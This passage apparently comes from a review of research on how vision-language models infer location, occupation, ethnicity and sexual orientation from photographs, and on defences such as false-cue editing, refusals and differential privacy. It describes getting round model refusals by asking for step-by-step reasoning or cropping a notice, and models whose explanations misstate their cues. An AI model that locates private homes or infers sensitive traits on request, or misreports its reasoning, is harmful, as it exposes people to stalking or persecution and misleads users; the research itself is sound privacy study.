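The highest scores come from street-view images. Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, picked random points in the world's largest cities and joined Google Street View images from each point into a panorama. They tested most models on 300 panoramas. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of them within 1 km and 82% within 25 km, but its average error was 141 km. Its guesses tended to be very close or very far off, probably because a station or shop sign can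 identify the place, while a building style may fit cities on two continents.

For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs with iPhones around six Californian cities, including selfies and pictures of private homes. They then tested how well AI models and 268 people could locate them. The people had little experience of the task but could search the internet. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 20% of the photographs within 564 metres of where they were taken, compared with 6% for the people. California's privacy law treats a location within that radius as precise.

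Shi and colleagues assembled 525 outdoor photographs from six regions of the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. Gemini 3 Flash located 26% of them to within 1 km and 58% to within 25 km, for less than 20 cents per photograph.

| Test | Photographs | Best result | Median error | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Cheng | 300 panoramas from large cities | 49% within 1 km | about 1 km | None |
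| Luo and colleagues | 500 phone photographs from California | 20% within 564 m | 4.6 km | 6% within 564 m, median error 37 km |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 outdoor photographs worldwide | 26% within 1 km | 9.2 km | None |

The 4.6 km median covers only the 85% of photographs for which Gemini gave a usable address, whereas people answered 99% of the time. The 20% and 6% figures are based on every photograph, so they are fairer to compare.

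Much of the improvement in Shi's test came from how the researchers questioned the model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 8% of the photographs within 1 km when they simply asked for the location, 11% when it could also search the web, and 17% with GeoTrace.

An agent can also search with the photograph itself. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one that estimates how hard a photograph is to place and then chooses its tools, such as cropping the image to a sign or searching online for similar pictures. The agent identified the country more than 11% more accurately than the VLMs alone, and more detailed locations about 5% more accurately. It also cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Accuracy was measured by matching place names, so these results can't be compared with the error distances in the table.

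### Why street-view scores may not carry over

Panoramas are probably easier to locate than private photographs. They show the view in every direction from a spot in a large city, whereas Nora's photograph shows one side of one house, with Nora in front of it. The models' training data may also include pictures of the same streets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on the Californian photographs than on the panoramas, although the smaller radius explains some of the difference.

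Tests on street-view images can understate what models could infer from personal photographs. Google blurs licence plates, removing a possible clue, and Luo and colleagues argue that the images' low resolution makes models look weaker than they would be with sharp phone photographs.

Photographs of homes were harder to locate than those of people in public places. Across the models that Luo and colleagues tested, the share of guesses within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower for homes, and about three points lower again when the photograph also showed an identifiable person. Nora's original photograph would belong to this last group, because the researchers count an attached porch as private space. However, they deliberately included house numbers and licence plates in some scenes, which probably made those scenes easier to locate than the average family photograph.

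### Jobs, incomes and relationships

Objects in a photograph can also suggest how someone lives. If a car beside Nora's porch displays a hospital parking permit, a VLM may infer where she works. Two name plates by the door may suggest that she lives with someone.

In 2024 Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues published the first study of how well vision-language models infer private attributes from photographs. They chose photographs with clues that didn't come from people in the picture, and the best model inferred the owners' attributes with up to 77.6% accuracy. According to *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the dataset has about 280 images, covers eight attributes and isn't public. Annotators judged what each photograph revealed, and their judgments were used as the correct answers. As with the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, the accuracy figure therefore doesn't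 apply to randomly chosen photographs, which may contain no clues.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, had better answers to check against. They collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China, who had already published them online, and compared the models' guesses with facts about those people. Another 60 people made the same guesses for some of the videos. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which could answer "unknown":

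| Attribute | Model answered | Model right when it answered | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74% | 79% | 67% |
| Age band | 81% | 50% | 56% |
| Education | 71% | 36% | 38% |
| Marital status | 37% | 67% | 48% |
| Income band | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Location | 74% | 37% | 31% |
| Occupation | 76% | 35% | 30% |

The researchers describe the models' ability as "superhuman", but the evidence is weak. The claim relies on the best model for each attribute and ignores the videos that model declined to judge. GPT-4o mini was right in 77% of its answers about occupation, but it answered in only 3.5% of cases. If "unknown" counts as a wrong answer, people did better than Qwen-VL-Max on every attribute except location. The people and the models also judged different material. The people made 600 judgements, six per video, which covers only about 100 of the 508 videos.

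The income result is especially poor. Qwen-VL-Max was right 18% of the time, while random guessing among the six income bands would be right about 17% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 58% when given a sample of frames from each video, but it produced an answer in only 29% of cases. Occupation is a more serious risk, since 35% is far above chance with 22 options. Marital status falls in between, because always answering "single" would have been right for about half of the videos.

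Video can also show routines, such as what someone does at work or who is with them at home. One model's accuracy on marital status fell from 72% to 61% when the frames were shuffled, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not score routines as a separate attribute, so it is unclear how reliably models can infer them.

### Explanations that point to the wrong cue

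Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models' explanations were accurate. They asked a model which objects had led to each guess and how much each had contributed, then hid one type of object and asked for the guess again. If the explanation was right, hiding an object the model had rated as important should have made the guess worse.

Hiding people in the photographs reduced the model's accuracy on occupation by 7 percentage points, and hiding televisions reduced its accuracy on income by 5 points. But hiding mobile phones raised its accuracy on location by almost 9 points, even though the model had rated their contribution at 93%. Across objects, the model's ratings agreed fairly well with the measured contributions for gender (a correlation of 0.71) but hardly at all for location (0.17).

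Someone who asks a model what to blur before posting a photograph may hide the wrong thing. The findings about which cues models use to locate photographs are less certain than they look, because they come from the models' own accounts of their reasoning. A model that mentions a street sign in 69% of its successful guesses might have made some of those guesses correctly without the sign.

### How harmless photographs add up

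A collection of photographs can show someone's routine even if each one reveals little. Suppose Nora has posted a picture of herself on her porch, then posts two more in the same coat, one outside the clinic where she works and one at a weekly choir practice. The coat links the three pictures, and so connects her home, her workplace and the place where she spends one evening a week.

In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models (VLMs) can connect separate images and text about a person. They invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description for each. The models had to decide whether different images belonged to the same person, match images with text, and follow chains of clues, such as from a face to a place to an identity. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 0.87 out of 1. A version with 4 billion parameters, an eighth of the size,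 scored almost the same, so this ability doesn't require the largest models.

The test shows what models can do when the clues are there, but not how often real albums contain them. The researchers deliberately linked each person's images through names, faces and other details. Real collections are messier and include photographs of other people's homes and friends, which could lead a model to combine two people into one profile.

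As with forum posts, a publisher can make it harder to link one person's photographs by removing consistent user numbers, although a distinctive coat or dog could still connect some of them.

Details can also add up within one photograph. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, sort visible details into four levels of risk:

1. Details that identify someone by themselves, such as a clear face or a passport number.
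2. Details that refer to a person or are sensitive once someone links them to a person, such as a full name or a diagnosis.
3. Details that help to identify someone in combination, such as age, occupation and clues to location.
4. Mostly harmless context, such as furniture.

Their formula combines these details into a score from 0 to 1. Compared with this score, models' own ratings of 6,736 images underestimated the risk, especially when it came from a combination of ordinary details. Gemini 3 Flash rated the images 0.17 too low on average without a description of the four levels, but adding the description almost eliminated the average error.

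When the researchers told Gemini to assume any faces were perfectly anonymised, it often gave risk scores near zero to images with sensitive medical details. A publisher who asks a model whether blurred photographs are safe could get the same false reassurance.

The scoring formula always ranks a single detail from a higher level above all the details from lower levels combined, so a full name scores higher than any combination of town, job, age and family background. That ranking can be wrong, because a common name may fit hundreds of people while Nora's combination of facts may fit only her. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash on images it had helped label, which may have improved its results.

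### Removing cues and planting false ones

The simplest defence is to remove the details that reveal the location. Shi and colleagues compared this with several kinds of editing, using GPT-5-mini with GeoTrace as the attacker. In the last column, higher values mean that the pixels match the original photograph more closely.

| Change to the photograph | Placed within 1 km | Placed within 25 km | Similarity (PSNR) |
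|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% | – |
| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% | 40.0 |
| Removing telling details | 10.9% | 44.0% | 30.2 |
| Having an image model change the apparent place | 9.5% | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Planting a few consistent false cues (GeoShift) | 2.5% | 9.1% | 33.8 |

Removing details from photographs made it harder for the model to find the exact spot but barely affected whether it found the right city. Luo and colleagues also found that blurring revealing details gave limited protection because the models could use other cues.

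Shi's team developed GeoShift, which uses a vision-language model to choose a false location with similar vegetation, climate and buildings. An image editor then changes a few details to match that location. In one photograph of a ship, GeoShift changed the ship's name, replaced "Berkeley" with "Sydney" and swapped the American flag for an Australian one.

GeoShift's edits protected photographs against more than one model. When Gemini 3 Flash planned the edits, the share of photographs placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 17% to 2.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 26% to 3.8% for Gemini. When a smaller open model planned them, the rates were 5.5% and 9.3%. The protection probably carries over because a false street sign can mislead any model that can read it. But both attackers were relatively small, fast models, and a stronger one might detect more inconsistencies. In 65% of the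 cases where GeoShift failed, the attacker had detected that the cues conflicted.

The researchers also let the attackers make three guesses and counted a success if any was right. Gemini then placed 9% of the edited photographs within 1 km of their true locations and 24% within 25 km. An attacker with several photographs of the same house would have another advantage if the program moved each one to a different false location.

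GeoShift suits someone who wants to post a holiday picture without showing where they are. It is less suitable for a dataset, where false details would mislead researchers just as they do in text. A convincing false address could also send a stalker to somebody else's home.

### Pixel changes and refusals

Another defence changes a photograph's pixels so slightly that people hardly notice. Fan and colleagues' program repeatedly adjusts the photograph to make a particular VLM more likely to answer "I don't know" to private questions while still answering ordinary ones. No colour value changes by more than 6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

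On 522 photographs, this worked well against the models for which the researchers had designed it:

| Model | Private questions answered before | After | Ordinary questions answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77% | 24% | 91% |
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 14% | 95% |
| Otter | 93% | 25% | 89% |

However, the protection largely failed when the researchers showed the altered photographs to a different model. A little of it carried over between BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs. The three models tested are old, and the method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide for their best models. A publisher also can't know which model an attacker will use, or change copies of a photograph that people have already downloaded. The test counted how often the models answered private questions, not how often they were right,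 so it doesn't show how much correct information the changes kept from an attacker.

The model's developer can also train it to refuse. GPT-5 refused 45% of the MultiPriv reasoning tasks, which lowered its overall score to 0.46, but it answered 91% of the rest correctly. Its refusal rate rose from 30% at the lowest reasoning setting to 68% at the highest. Refusals can therefore prevent a lot of casual misuse, but a model with a low score may still be able to make these inferences.

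Protections against geolocation are easy to get around. In Luo's test, GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the photographs. When the researchers asked it to reason about the visible clues first, it answered for 74% of those it had skipped and placed 12% of them within 564 metres. In the GEO-Detective tests, both the agent and ordinary models stopped guessing when a photograph carried a visible notice saying that geolocation is not allowed. However, an attacker could crop the notice out or choose a model that refuses less often. Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, refused only about 1% of the MultiPriv tasks.

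## Ethnicity and sexual orientation inferred from faces and bodies

Models can also guess ethnicity and sexual orientation from a person's face or body. People who discuss this research often run three claims together:

- A model can predict how other people would label someone.
- A model can predict how someone identifies.
- A model can detect a biological trait.

A study's labels determine which claim it can support. Strangers who saw Nora's unblurred face might call her white, though she might write "Armenian" on a census form. A model that agreed with the strangers would then be wrong about how she sees herself. People assigned FairFace's race labels by looking at the photographs, so the models trained on CommonPool's blurred images were predicting those people's judgements. The biological claim is the hardest to support, because researchers would have to rule out lighting, cameras, hairstyles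 and everything else that differs between groups for social reasons.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally assume nobody can do. They used three collections with about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients, and compared the networks' predictions with the race that patients had reported (Asian, Black or White).

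Like the study of nursing notes, the studies of faces and bodies measured how often a model gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random person outside it. Researchers usually call this AUC, but "paired accuracy" is a plainer name.

On new patients from the same collection, the networks scored 97–99%. On the other two collections they scored 91–98%, so they hadn't simply learned the habits of one hospital. The method also worked on other kinds of scan, though less well on mammograms (81%). The researchers then tried to find the cue:

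| What the model had to work with | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | over 95% |
| Body-mass index alone | 55% |
| Diagnoses alone | 52–61% |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 64–65% |
| X-ray without its brightest areas, such as bone | 94.5–96% |
| X-ray with added noise | 74–80% |
| Blurred X-ray | 64–72% |

No single part of the body was essential for recognising race. In most cases, a network could do it almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. The researchers also filtered out the coarse shapes until the radiologists among them couldn't tell that the picture was an X-ray, and a network still recognised race well.

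A network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 75%, which fits less well with the other results. The network may have had fewer images to learn from, or disease may matter more than the diagnosis labels suggest.

These results support the claim about identity, since the labels were the patients' own answers, but they don't show that race is a biological trait visible in the chest. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social construct and point out that people vary more genetically within races than between them.

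One of the three collections, MIMIC-CXR, is a public dataset without patients' names. Deleting the race column from a dataset like this wouldn't hide patients' race from someone who could train a network on other labelled X-rays.

### What the X-ray models may be using

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that hospital routines explained their result, because patients in two of the collections had their X-rays taken in the same places and presumably in the same way. Later work suggests the X-rays may not have been taken in the same way. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that the beam entered from the front in 75.9% of chest X-rays of White patients, 68.9% of those of Black patients and 66.1% of those of Hispanic patients. X-rays are often taken this way when a patient is too ill to stand. The beam's direction is only a weak clue to race, but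 a network can combine it with many others. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by William Lotter in which technical factors like this contributed heavily to race recognition.

The generative-AI study also found that a classifier was more likely to classify patients as Black when their collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs. This could reflect anatomy, how patients stood, or where the machine was. The study's expert panel was similarly cautious about bone density, because nutrition and environment can affect it.

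Brightness is another possible explanation. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model could recognise race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey, without information about the body's shape. Sutariya and Petersen report that it could. Gichoya's team had found no signal in the average brightness of tissues, but an average discards most of the information in these counts.

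In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a race classifier and selected the X-rays it labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. They then had AI models describe how the two groups differed. The descriptions of the White group featured implanted ports, breathing tubes and abnormalities, while seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian group were about normal findings.

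The evidence is too weak to support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that race recognition depends largely on non-biological differences like these. The classifier may not have used the differences that the program described, and the program can report only differences that can be put into words. It also ranked the right description first for only 47% of the image sets in its own benchmark.

Heart ultrasound better supports the idea that the cues are not biological. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and carried over poorly from one institution to another. A biological marker should have carried over better. The chest X-ray networks worked at other hospitals, so the two kinds of scan may contain different cues. Nobody has fully explained the chest X-ray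 result.

A model that could learn race doesn't necessarily use it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose diseases from X-rays, then tested how well race could be read from its internal features. Paired accuracy was only 64%. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered this accuracy from 62% to 59% on another hospital's images, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Cropping made no difference on images from the original hospital.

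Researchers disagree about how much diagnostic models rely on race. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes MIT research in which models seemed to use race as a shortcut. Sutariya and Petersen summarise work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that the features of ordinary diagnostic models contain about as much racial information as those of a network trained on everyday pictures.

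### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating site. They counted people as gay if their profiles sought a partner of the same sex. A network built to recognise celebrities turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned to separate gay from straight people with those numbers. The table gives paired accuracy:

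| Who judged | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People, one photograph | 61% | 54% |
| Model, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Model, five photographs | 91% | 83% |

The labels came from people's own profiles, so the study supports the claim about identity, at least for white Americans choosing pictures to attract a partner. Wang and Kosinski also found that a model using only the outline of the face, which people can't easily change by grooming, scored 75% for men and 63% for women. They argued that this fits a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

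Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that much of the difference was superficial. In the study's composite pictures, the average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, unlike the average gay woman. Both gay composites showed glasses, and the straight man had more facial hair than the gay man. The critics surveyed 8,000 Americans, whose answers about make-up, glasses and beards largely matched the pictures. Eight yes-or-no questions gave a paired accuracy of 70% among women, about the same as the model achieved with one photograph.

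The critics also argued that camera angle could explain the differences in facial outline. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower than gay men do, a model will detect differences in face shape even if their faces have the same shape.

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating photographs, this time without limiting them to one race or country. The main model scored 68% for men and 77% for women. The models still worked after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair, and head angle did not correlate with sexual orientation. These results suggest that glasses, facial hair and camera angle do not fully explain the models' performance. However, the test of camera angle was weak because Leuner had already discarded photographs in which the head tilted up or down by more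 than 10 degrees.

Leuner also reduced each face to 25 coloured squares, or to a single one, which removes its shape. A model trained on these highly blurred images still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. The model may have used colour to identify the website each photograph came from, so these scores may not mean that blurred faces reveal sexual orientation. About 90% of the gay men's photographs that Leuner downloaded, and 93% of the gay women's, came from sites only for gay men or gay women, while all of the straight people's came from a general site. If the sites had members from different countries or processed pictures differently, a model could tell them apart by colour without learning anything about sexual orientation. The same problem could have raised Leuner's other scores.

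In *Author Note*, updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang respond that two independent teams have replicated their study. One replication is Leuner's, and the other is Dawei Wang's 2022 paper *Presentation in self-posted facial images can expose sexual orientation*, whose title points to self-presentation, as the critics did. There is therefore fairly good evidence that dating photographs reveal something about sexual orientation, but poor evidence for a biological cause.

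### Why 91% is misleading

The 91% accuracy figure applies only when the model chooses between two men, one of whom is already known to be gay, as The Economist noted in *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, and nobody supplies such pairs in real life.

Suppose 70 of 1,000 men are gay. With a paired accuracy of 91%, a gay man ranks above 91% of the 930 straight men on average. The other 84 straight men rank above him, which is more than the number of gay men in the group. With one photograph and an accuracy of 81%, the average number of straight men ranked above him rises to 177.

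Wang and Kosinski ran a test with these proportions, using five photographs of each man. Of the 100 men whom the model ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were gay, including nine of the top ten. The model would mislabel many people if someone used it to sort a population, but it is a threat to the few gay men it ranks highest. The photographs came from dating profiles, and the model might do worse on passport pictures or holiday snaps.

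Andrew Gelman and colleagues made a similar objection about minorities, and suggested that such a classifier should be able to answer "unsure".

### Faces altered to "look" gay or straight

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested two commercial vision-language models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI's GPT family. Both consistently refused when shown a face and asked if the person was gay or straight. When shown two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

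When asked, the same models often altered a face to make it "look" gay or straight. Datta and colleagues took 1,002 AI-generated faces and requested eight versions of each, combining four racial or ethnic labels with "gay" or "straight". They told the models not to add symbols or other people, because in a pilot the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners. Gemini refused only five of the 8,016 requests. GPT refused about 24%, and refused requests for "gay" versions more often than for "straight" ones.

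The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones. Accuracy was 83–84% for Gemini's pictures and 87–88% for GPT's, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained to separate two random halves of the "gay" pictures did no better than chance, as expected. Backgrounds didn't explain the difference, since accuracy was still 85% on cropped faces. Expressions explained some of it, because accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers kept only fairly neutral faces.

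These figures measure how consistently the models apply a stereotype. The people in the pictures don't exist, so they have no sexual orientation to detect. The study uses the models as stand-ins for people, so it is evidence about how others might label someone. The researchers also had the models make faces look as if the person did or didn't have a criminal record, and classifiers told those apart with 71–87% accuracy, which is not evidence that a face reveals a conviction.

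The stereotypes also affected what the models wrote. Datta and colleagues gave the models the altered pictures, without mentioning the alterations, and asked for short character sketches. Sketches of the "gay" versions mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often, while sketches of the "straight" versions mentioned sports such as soccer more often. A model that refuses to guess a person's orientation may therefore still describe that person according to the stereotype.

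### Exposure and wrong labels

A gay man whose sexual orientation is inferred from a photograph faces the same danger whether the cue was his jaw or his glasses. Datta and colleagues report that 66 countries criminalise sex between people of the same sex and that six UN member states can punish it with death.

The type of cue affects who gets the wrong label. Grooming and photography habits vary between countries and change with fashion, so a model that relies on them and was trained on American dating profiles will probably make more mistakes elsewhere, including in countries where a mistake can lead to an arrest. For example, a straight man could come under suspicion because he wears glasses and takes selfies from above.

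A government might also use a classifier that doesn't work. The psychologist Alexander Todorov, one of the study's critics, argued that merely discussing such systems could encourage repressive governments to try them. Kosinski answered that gay people and policymakers urgently need to know about the risk. Both concerns are reasonable whether or not the biological theory is true.

### Removing attributes from training data

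Developers can try to stop models from learning to describe people in these terms. *Safe-LLaVA*, published in 2026, presents a cleaned version of the training data for LLaVA, an open VLM. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the text accompanying each picture for mentions of age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. It changed "A young Asian man is reading a book" to "A person is reading a book", and replaced answers to direct questions about these traits with a refusal.

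The researchers checked 500 examples by hand and found such details in 146. GPT-4o had corrected 132 of these, or 90%. It had also flagged 28 examples that contained nothing to remove. The model trained on the cleaned data did about as well as the original on four general tests with the human-related material taken out, scoring slightly lower on two and up to three points higher on the other two.

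Instructions and refusals seem to work less well. When the researchers told four existing open models not to reveal biometric information, most still answered nearly every question about it. GPT-4o refused all the direct questions in their benchmark but still mentioned biometric traits when asked to describe a picture.

Cleaning the text doesn't change the photographs, so anyone who has them can train another model to infer the same traits. The cleaned model may also retain information that it no longer outputs, much as Sutariya and Petersen's diagnostic network retained some information about race. Sexual orientation isn't on the list of traits to remove, although taking gender out of a caption removes one clue to it.

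## Differential privacy, synthetic data and restricted access

Researchers have tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, and a better attack might defeat any of them. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, and this limit holds regardless of what an attacker knows or learns later. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. A publisher can also restrict who sees the data, or release none of it.

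### The guarantee in odds

Suppose a program M turns a dataset into an output, such as a table of counts or a trained model. Let D be a dataset with Nora's record and D′ the same dataset without it. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets (in either order) and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter. With ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely with Nora's record as without it. Someone who sees the output can therefore multiply their odds that her record was in the data by at most 2.7. With ε = 11, they could multiply the odds by about 60,000. The last column shows how sure an observer could become after starting at 50%:

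| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 11 | about 60,000 times | 99.998% |

Programs meet the definition by adding randomness. In a survey method called randomised response, each person secretly flips a coin before answering a sensitive question. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" at random. People whose true answer is "yes" say "yes" 75% of the time, and everyone else says it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. No single answer reveals much, but if 30% of a large group say "yes", the researcher can work out that the true share is about 10%.

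Many real systems use a looser version with a second number, δ (delta), a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.

There is no agreed safe value of ε. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of private text generators, cites NIST advice in support of treating values up to 5, or only up to 1, as strong. A vendor's claim of differential privacy promises very little if it doesn't give ε. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes re-identification impossible.

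### What a private model can still infer

Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what a person's own participation reveals. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) illustrates this with a smoker called Rick, who joins a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer raises his premiums. By the standard of differential privacy, the study hasn't violated his privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without him.

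The same reasoning applies to ethnicity. A model trained on a large forum will learn that people who mention an Armenian-speaking grandmother are usually of Armenian descent. Thousands of posts may support that pattern, so removing Nora's hardly changes it, and a differentially private model can learn it too. The model can then predict the ethnicity of anyone who writes a similar post, including people who were never in the training data.

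In a simpler example from Nanayakkara and Hullman's *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024), published statistics show that most people in a region belong to one racial group, so an observer can guess with high confidence that Alice, who lives there, belongs to it. They note that preventing all such inferences would also prevent most scientific research. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) likewise says that concluding that a smoker is more likely to get lung cancer is a legitimate inference, but learning from a particular smoker's survey record that he has it is a disclosure.

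Differential privacy therefore defends against memorisation and against linking a record to a person, but not against inferring attributes from ordinary words or photographs, which is often the greater risk after masking.

### What counts as one record

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but text has no natural records. The developer has to choose the unit, and Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, discuss the main choices:

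- A word or sentence. This can hide a password, but a fact like Nora's job may come up in many sentences.
- A document. This protects one post, but not what someone could learn from all of Nora's posts together.
- Everything one person wrote. This is closest to how Dwork and colleagues meant the definition.

Differential privacy protects a fact less when it appears in several records. If the limit for one record is ε, the limit for k records together is kε. If a developer sets ε = 2 per post and Nora mentions her wife in five posts, the limit for all five is 10, which means that including them can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. This is a worst case, and Brown and colleagues note that the real leakage is often smaller.

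Protecting everything Nora wrote doesn't protect what others wrote about her. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages, or even her whole conversation with Bob, doesn't remove the divorce from the data. Similarly, a friend of Nora's might post, "Nora Bell and her wife are finally getting their porch fixed." A guarantee for Nora's own posts wouldn't cover that sentence. The leak would be limited if the guarantee applied to the friend's posts, but the limit would weaken with each additional friend who mentioned the marriage.

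One person's data can also expose their relatives. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) gives the example of a genome, which contains information about close family members who never gave a sample.

To protect everything about a person as one unit, a developer would first have to find every text that refers to that person, by name or otherwise, which masking software can't do. A developer also can't assume that widely shared facts are harmless, because a large group can keep a secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents, for about a year before publishing anything.

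Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. This rule would exclude private messages, but it is hard to apply to a neighbourhood forum, where users write for their neighbours but anyone can read the posts.

### Noise added to single words

Some anonymisation tools work through a text one word at a time, adding random noise to the numbers in each word's embedding and then replacing the word with one whose embedding is close to the result. "Nurse" might become "midwife" or, with more noise, "carpenter".

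These tools usually rely on a distance-based version of differential privacy, in which the limit for two inputs x and x′ is

e^(ε × d(x, x′))

where d is the distance between them. Suppose ε is 1, "nurse" is at distance 1 from "midwife" and at distance 6 from "bookkeeper". An output can be at most 2.7 times as likely if the original word was "nurse" rather than "midwife", but up to 403 times as likely if it was "nurse" rather than "bookkeeper". The plain definition would allow only 2.7 in both cases. The distance-based version may hide which caring job Nora has, while still revealing that she has one.

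Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) identify further problems in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*. The program replaces each word with exactly one other, so the guarantee applies only among texts of the same length. The budget also grows with the text. Nora's masked post has 54 words, counting the placeholders, so a budget of 1 per word under the plain definition adds up to 54, which allows a factor of e^54, a 24-digit number. This growth can be hard to see in distance-based versions, because ε stays small while longer texts are further apart.

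*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) presents this adding up more favourably, as a way to extend a word-level guarantee to a whole document. That is mathematically correct, but a total budget of 54 guarantees almost no privacy.

Mattern and colleagues also tested whether the noise hides who wrote a text. They trained programs on 10,000 film reviews by ten prolific IMDb users to recognise the author and to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing. The ε values for noise are distance-based, so they can't be compared with those in the earlier table.

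| Reviews | Author, attacker trained on originals | Author, attacker trained on altered reviews | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Noise, ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Noise, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Noise, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The noise seems to work well until the attacker trains on altered reviews, which anyone who knows the method can produce. Swapping words leaves sentence length and word order unchanged, and these also identify writers. The swaps also damage grammar. At ε = 8, 17% of the replacements were a different part of speech, such as an adjective in place of a noun.

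Mattern and colleagues recommend paraphrasing the text instead, with limited randomness in the choice of each word. Paraphrasing protected authors about as well as the strongest noise and preserved much more of each review's opinion, but its total privacy budget also grows with the length of the text. The tests used ten authors with about 1,000 reviews each, who are unusually easy to tell apart, so the scores overstate the risk to a typical reviewer.

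Krčo and colleagues included word-level noise in RAT-Bench, and it was also in the AURA tests, but it didn't solve the problem in either.

### Training a model privately

Private training adds noise to what a model learns and leaves the text unchanged. The usual method, called DP-SGD, repeats three steps:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the model.
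2. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no example can have a large effect.
3. It adds the changes together, adds random noise, and updates the model.

Large batches help because the same amount of noise matters less when many examples contribute.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens collected for an earlier model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a privacy budget of at most 2 and batches of about 518,000 examples. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, even when they counted near-copies, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some.

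The unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units, and their sampling could include a document up to seven times. With seven copies of Nora's post, the limit would be 14, or a factor of about 1.2 million. The memorisation test is reassuring about copying, but it didn't measure what the model could infer about the author of a new post.

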